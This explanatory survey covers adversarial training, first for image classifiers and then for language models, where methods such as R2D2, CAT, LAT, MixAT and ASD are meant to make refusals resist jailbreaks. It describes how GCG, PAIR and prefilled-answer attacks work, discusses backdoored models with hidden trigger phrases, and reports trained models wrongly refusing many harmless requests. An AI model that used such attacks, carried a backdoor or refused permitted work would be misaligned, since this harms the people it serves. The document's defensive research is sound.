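In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on test images declines. This sets PGD training apart from ordinary training, where test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. Rice and colleagues named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and found it across several datasets, networks and threat models.

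Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured the effect in 18-layer networks trained with PGD-10 at 8/255. They compared ReLUs with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape. Robust accuracy on test images is under PGD-20 with five restarts:

| Dataset and unit | Robust, training images, last checkpoint | Robust, test images, last | Robust, test images, best | Clean, last | Clean, best |
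|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% | 83.73% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% | 80.55% | 80.57% |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 79.87% | 18.81% | 25.91% | 51.58% | 51.05% |
| CIFAR-100, SiLU | 37.81% | 24.29% | 25.82% | 52.65% | 52.18% |

The "best" checkpoint has the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images. On CIFAR-100, the final ReLU network correctly classified about 80% of attacked training images but only 19% of attacked test images. Its robust test accuracy had fallen by more than seven percentage points since its best checkpoint.

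Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline happens even when the training attack works. PGD still finds damaging changes, and the network learns to resist them, but only around images it has seen many times. The remedies therefore differ, because a stronger training attack doesn't supply new images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that early stopping lets plain PGD training match nearly all the gains claimed for newer methods, with a robust error of 43.2% under PGD. This suggests that many apparent improvements came from the choice of when to stop training. Standard weight penalties and common data augmentations did not beat early stopping. But clean accuracy often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked, so stopping early can leave it lower, by 2.1 points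 for the CIFAR-10 ReLU network.

SiLU nearly eliminated the decline. On CIFAR-100, the final SiLU network was 5.5 points more robust than the final ReLU network. But on CIFAR-10, SiLU was less robust than ReLU at both the best and the last checkpoint, so preventing overfitting did not by itself produce a better classifier. Averaging the weights during training also helps, and gave PGD a six-point gain in the FastAT Benchmark.

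More data addresses the cause of the gap between training and test robustness more directly. Singla and colleagues note that only early stopping and methods that added unlabelled images had reduced this gap. They also report that in Rice and colleagues' experiments, larger networks generalised better, although training for longer did not improve generalisation, so excess capacity is probably not the main problem.

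### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on ordinary images, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely. This helps when there are few labelled images. On harder datasets such as ImageNet, networks struggle to fit even the training images, and an additional constraint can lower accuracy.

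Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For the ten CIFAR-100 models with an exact architecture match, the gap was 14.0 points. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images per class, and either difference could explain its larger gap.

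Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable in some settings. In one such setting, the label is 1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label 99.9% of the time. With a budget of 0.06, an attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label. A classifier that uses this average is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses just the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because 0.06 is too small to change a 1 into a −1.

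No classifier can combine the advantages of both. A clean input whose strong feature is wrong looks exactly like an attacked input of the opposite class whose strong feature is right but whose weak features the attacker has reversed. A classifier must give both inputs the same label, so if it relies on the weak features to label the clean input correctly, it mislabels the attacked one. The first kind makes up 5% of clean inputs and the second kind 95% of attacked inputs, so gaining one point of clean accuracy this way lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

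More data or a larger network can't change this, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. But the bound requires the strong feature to be wrong sometimes, since if it were always right, one classifier could be perfect on both measures. The example therefore proves that a trade-off can exist, but whether one exists for photographs at 8/255 is an empirical question.

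### TRADES

TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), lets the person training the network directly control the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. It starts by splitting robust error into the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack and the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can turn into errors. For the wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, these shares were 12.7% and about 41.5%.

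The training loss has a term for each part:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The first term is then 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With $\beta = 5$, the second term contributes 1.13, so training mainly makes the prediction more stable.

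Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training. A very large $\beta$ would favour a network that gives every image the same probabilities, which is stable but useless for classification. The second term doesn't contain the true label, so the attack that maximises it can't leak the label as FGSM does, and the term also works on unlabelled images.

On RobustBench, TRADES has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for PGD training with the same architecture. TRADES thus gains about nine points of robust accuracy and loses about two of clean accuracy, although its entry uses a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.031. PGD training with early stopping reached 85.34% and 53.42% with a network twice as wide. Part of TRADES's original advantage may therefore have come from a comparison with a PGD network that had trained for too long.

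The best $\beta$ depends on the network. With $\beta$ fixed, wider networks tend to have better clean accuracy but less stable predictions, so a value chosen on a narrow network can be too low for a wide one. This may explain why widening a network sometimes improves robustness less than expected.

### How far the trade-off can shrink

On CIFAR-10, additional training images raised both clean and robust accuracy, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. One method from 2020, applied to a 70-layer network, reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy with the original training images, and 91.10% and 65.87% with additional images. Since the architecture was unchanged, a shortage of data caused much of the earlier loss in accuracy.

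Another approach combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists one such mixture with 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single robust network of the same size as the mixture's robust part, also trained with 50 million generated images, has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. The mixture gains almost two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, but the user has to run two networks.

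Robust models still generally have lower clean accuracy than ordinary classifiers. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 74.87% and 96.08%. Some ordinary models also use better architectures or more data, so a matched comparison would show a smaller gap. Of the 186 models Bunzel examined, only two had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points.

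### Scaling laws

To find out how much further size and data could take adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how its loss changes with both. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The networks saw almost every image only once, so repeated training on the same images could not cause overfitting. Seven settings of the image generators gave different levels of quality. For images as good as real ones, their main formula is

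$$L = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $a$, $b$ and $E$ are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With poorer images, $B$ and $E$ change, so more data helps less and the final loss is higher.

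Training takes about 7,822 arithmetic operations per weight per image, compared with about 6 per weight per token for a language model. The number is higher partly because of the ten-step attack and partly because each convolutional weight is used repeatedly across the image. The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With high-quality images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so a hundred times as much computation should go into a network about nine times as large and a dataset about eleven times as large. With the lowest-quality images, most of the extra computation should go into a larger network.

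By this measure, the previous best CIFAR-10 model was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, using the same amount of computation. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They also estimate that a network half the ideal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation, which is useful because smaller networks need less computation to run.

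Their largest model reached 73.71% robust accuracy, but the formula predicts slow further gains and a plateau near 90%. Reaching that plateau would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024. Their best model took somewhat more than $10^{21}$, so the prediction extends the curve by a factor of several hundred million, and its exact value deserves little confidence. Experiments directly support the more immediate finding that a better balance between model size and data raises robustness without extra compute.

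### When the altered image no longer fits its label

The limit is below 100% partly because an attack can change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to label the 2,629 altered test images that their best model misclassified. If people labeled all the other altered images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

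They judged 727 of the images invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. For 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimate for people 96.46%.

The agreement between the human score and the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence. The human score comes from three people on the research team, which is a very small sample. The attack targeted the model, not the people, and it didn't cause all their errors, since they also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images when unaltered. Still, the study gives good reason to think that a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change the correct answer in images of 32 by 32 pixels. If so, perfect accuracy on the standard benchmark would require a model to give some images labels that no longer fit them.

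### Current scores and the objection to synthetic data

The best reliable AutoAttack score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is 73.71%, from a model by Bartoldson and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. MeanSparse is listed higher, at 75.28%, but it adds an operation to the same model that seems to have hindered AutoAttack without adding robustness. When testers replaced the operation's gradient with a more useful approximation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original model. The list's newest entries date from 2024. The 2026 work on noise and bilateral filters reported a gain of 0.6 points over the previous best.

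On ImageNet at 4/255, the 30 robust models in Bunzel's comparison average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy. The strongest classifier listed by Reznik and colleagues had 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it was tested on only 1,000 images, so that figure is uncertain by about ±3 points.

The leading CIFAR-10 models all depend on synthetic images, and Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that this may inflate their scores. They found that the synthetic images resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, measured by features rather than raw pixels. Robustness also improved most on the test images with the closest synthetic matches. Training on only the most similar synthetic images, about 1% of the total, gave robustness comparable to training on the full set. They conclude that models are in effect training on near-duplicates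 of the test images.

Having more data naturally produces some of this similarity. If a generator produces thousands of times as many images as the original training set, the closest match to a test image will usually be closer, even if the generator has never seen the test set. Extra data is also supposed to help by filling the gaps between training images. The 1% experiment selects images by comparing them with the test set, which is impossible for images a model has yet to encounter. It shows that the useful synthetic images are those near the test images, but not that the rest wouldn't help with new photographs.

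The objection still affects how to read the scores. CIFAR-10 is small and narrow, and a generator may cover it far more thoroughly than it could cover photographs in general. Results on ImageNet are consistent with this. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that earlier attempts to use synthetic images for ImageNet brought limited improvements. In their larger experiments, the training loss began to oscillate and the networks overfitted, so they had to change the training procedure.

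Generators can also help in ways that don't depend on the number of images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. It reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the same diffusion model had also generated the synthetic training images, so the gain came from information that the classifier had not learned from the images alone. Testing these classifiers on newly collected photographs would help show how much of their robustness extends beyond these benchmarks.

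## Adversarial training of language models

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request may answer it once someone rewords it. Adversarial training can make refusals harder to get around. As with image classifiers, it combines an inner search for damaging inputs with an outer update of the weights. But text has no equivalent of the small range within which each pixel can change, and the network has to produce a whole answer instead of a label.

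### From wrong labels to harmful answers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its answer one token at a time. The network first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a step along it almost always ends at a point that matches no token, so no typed prompt could produce it. Rounding solves this problem for pixels because moving a value to the nearest of 256 levels barely affects the attack. But the token nearest to a slightly changed embedding is usually the original one, so rounding would undo the attack.

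Adversarial training also has a different goal for language models than for classifiers. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts label invariance, where a small change to the input must not alter the prediction, with output safety, where the model must avoid harmful content whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Lower is better, but a model that refused everything would score 0%, so they also count how many harmless requests the model still answers. A common test is XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that includes innocent uses of words such as "kill".

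### Searching over tokens

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced 510 harmful requests for testing models and a training method called R2D2. Its inner maximisation is GCG, an automated search that uses gradients to find tokens that make a chosen harmful answer more likely. A full search took 20 minutes per prompt on one A100 GPU for a model with 7 billion weights. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 altered prompts and continues each search from where it last stopped, an idea borrowed from the "free" training of image classifiers. Before each weight update, it runs five more search steps on eight of these prompts. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s.

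Mazeika and colleagues compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model rewrites the request:

| Attack success rate | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unaltered | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |

Training on GCG prompts protected the model, R2D2, well against GCG but only slightly against rewriting attacks. It seemed to reduce usefulness only a little, since R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, and a comparable chat model scored 6.5.

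That test missed a serious problem with R2D2, which often refused harmless requests phrased as commands. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that it refused to tell a story when the request was a command but agreed when it was a polite question. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written in the same style. Many standard benchmarks also leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat, which can hide refusals. With this formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions.

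### Moving the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the token search by attacking the embeddings directly. Their method, CAT, changes the embedding of every token in the request within a small Euclidean distance, using ten gradient steps. Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The attack makes the harmful answer as likely as it can:

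$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta).$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big],$$

where $u$ is an ordinary request and $v$ a good answer to it. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. A model could satisfy both by refusing everything, so the third term preserves useful answers. In practice the terms have different weights, and training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

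The second term has no lower limit. The loss falls by another 2.3 each time the harmful answer becomes ten times less likely, however unlikely it already is. When this term dominated training, models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues weakened the term's effect beyond a threshold. A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples. It sets a finite target for how much training should favour the refusal over the harmful answer, relative to the original model.

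They tested both methods on 40 harmful requests, so one request is worth 2.5 points. Each cell shows the rate before and after training:

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
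| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |

Robustness to changed embeddings therefore carried over to real tokens, although CAT gave Mistral and Phi-3 little or no protection against PAIR.

CAT uses 20 forward and backward passes to generate an adversarial example, while R2D2 uses 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a full CAPO run needs 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. They assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 75. The difference in GPU time is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several of these methods, lists about 13 GPU-hours for CAT on Zephyr and 128 for R2D2.

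### Moving the internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks activations deeper in the network, which one layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that these activations represent more abstract features, so attacking them might help remove the source of a harmful behaviour. They used PGD to change the activations at four layers, limiting the change at each layer separately, and attacked only the prompt's token positions.

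They also compared the compute for each kind of attack with that of refusal training, which uses the same refusals and harmful answers but no attack:

| Training attack | What it changes | Relative number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens | 6,558 |
| Embedding attack | Token embeddings | 9 |
| Embedding attack with LAT | Embeddings and activations at four layers | 9 |

For Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta, the attack success rates were:

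| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Embedding attack with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer already begun | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement in the last two rows. The Llama 3 comparison has no run with only the embedding attack, so it doesn't show how much the latent attack added.

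Accuracy on exam questions fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could easily miss indirect refusals. When *MixAT* tested the released model on XSTest, it answered 63.6% of the prompts, compared with 98.0% for the original Llama 3. In a later test in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), the released model answered 52.8% and the original 80.0%. Of the 117 refusals in that test, 115 were indirect.

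LAT can also suppress a behaviour when nobody knows which prompt triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model give harmful answers. One model's answers to prompts containing the phrase initially scored −6.95 for harmlessness. The score rose to −1.27 after ordinary preference training and to 2.78 with LAT, although neither training run used the phrase.

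### Combining attacks and widening the data

The method introduced in *MixAT* applies the embedding attack to paraphrased requests as well as to the originals. Each search can therefore start from a prompt that is already more damaging. Like AutoAttack, its evaluation counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds. These are the results for Zephyr 7B:

| Training | Broken by any attack | XSTest prompts answered | Estimated training cost |
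|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 70.0% | 50.8% | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

On Zephyr, MixAT was more robust than R2D2 and CAT and refused fewer harmless prompts. One version of LAT answered even more of the harmless prompts in XSTest (93.2%), but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. The trade-off was worse on Llama 3 8B, where attacks succeeded on 25.0% of harmful requests and the model answered only 40.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

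Even with a strong inner attack, training can miss phrasings that its data doesn't cover. Hu and colleagues argue that this is why models that resist elaborate attacks can still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a text generator to produce varied prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, keeps the 16 most effective and applies the embedding attack to them. Training image classifiers on synthetic images widens the range of inputs in a similar way.

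Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested DAT and LAT alongside their own method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), on 100 harmful requests:

| Model and training | Broken by any attack | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
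| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% |

*MixAT* had reported an attack success rate of only 40.0% for the same LAT model. The later test used different requests and added new attacks, including prompts from a text generator, which alone succeeded on 92% of the requests. Results vary between papers even for the same attack, so a low rate is hard to interpret without the details of the test. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 47.8% in *HarmBench* but 7.5% in *MixAT*, again on different requests.

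### Whether weak training attacks give false robustness

In image classifiers, one-step training can produce high scores with no resistance to stronger attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this most directly in language models by training Gemma 2B using CAPO with one full-size step on the embeddings instead of ten. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5% with one-step training and to 17.5% with ten-step training. The one-step model therefore resisted a much longer search over tokens, but the test covered only one model and one attack. GCG also uses the model's gradients, so gradient masking could have made it less effective. A rewriting attack such as PAIR would have been a useful check.

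Xhonneux and colleagues checked their trained models for gradient masking by removing the limit on the size of the embedding attack's perturbations. The attack then succeeded against every model they examined, so the gradients had not become useless. However, gradients can be useful for finding large perturbations and still be misleading within the limit used in training. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. At that correlation, their reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, so this is weak support for substituting one attack for the other.

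PAIR succeeds far more often than GCG against R2D2, even though PAIR doesn't use gradients. In an image classifier with a fixed perturbation budget, this would suggest gradient masking. It is weaker evidence here because GCG adds tokens while PAIR rewrites the request, so the two attacks search different sets of prompts. R2D2 may instead have learned to resist the kind of change it saw in training.

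*MixAT* provides clearer evidence that training on a limited attack gives limited robustness. After training on paraphrases alone, Zephyr gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests under the paraphrasing attack but 55.0% under GCG. The training attacks also have to be updated as the model changes. When they were all generated against the original Llama 3 instead of the current weights, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

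A training attack doesn't have to be as strong as the strongest test attack to be useful. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training against added text of one length can protect against quadratically longer additions. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why training with embedding attacks helps against changes to the original input, in a simplified model with a linear embedding. Protection can still depend on which model an attack is derived from. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) that latent adversarial training made Llama 2 more resistant to internal attacks derived from other models but less resistant to those derived from its own activations.

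### Refusals that go no deeper than the opening

A model can also pass a test by learning a single refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to unaltered harmful requests from the DAT-trained Qwen model, and 99.66% were identical. Training had made the model more likely to give its stock refusal and far less likely to give other refusals.

They then supplied the beginning of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Direct refusals disappeared within eight tokens. The model usually stopped or repeated itself meaninglessly, and it complied in only a minority of cases. The low attack success rate was therefore partly real, but the model had not learned to refuse once a harmful answer had begun.

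The training loss helps explain this, because it raises the probability of a fixed refusal and lowers that of a fixed harmful answer but doesn't directly control what the model writes after any other opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always returns to a refusal after such an opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model can set its probabilities after each opening independently, which real networks can't fully do because they use the same weights for every opening. This problem is similar to the degenerate minimum in one-step training, but it lies in the outer minimisation, so even a perfect search for harmful prompts would not fix it.

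ASD instead trains on harmful answers that the model itself produces under attack. At each token, it moves the model's probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that sees the original request followed by the same partial answer. The copy often switches to a refusal, so the model can learn to do the same. The ASD-trained Qwen model still refused directly in a substantial share of cases after eight tokens of a compliant answer.

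However, this model refused 92% of XSTest's harmless questions about definitions, while the original refused none. A separate loss term keeps answers to ordinary requests close to the frozen copy's. After one round of ASD, Llama 3 answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts when training included this term and none when it was left out.
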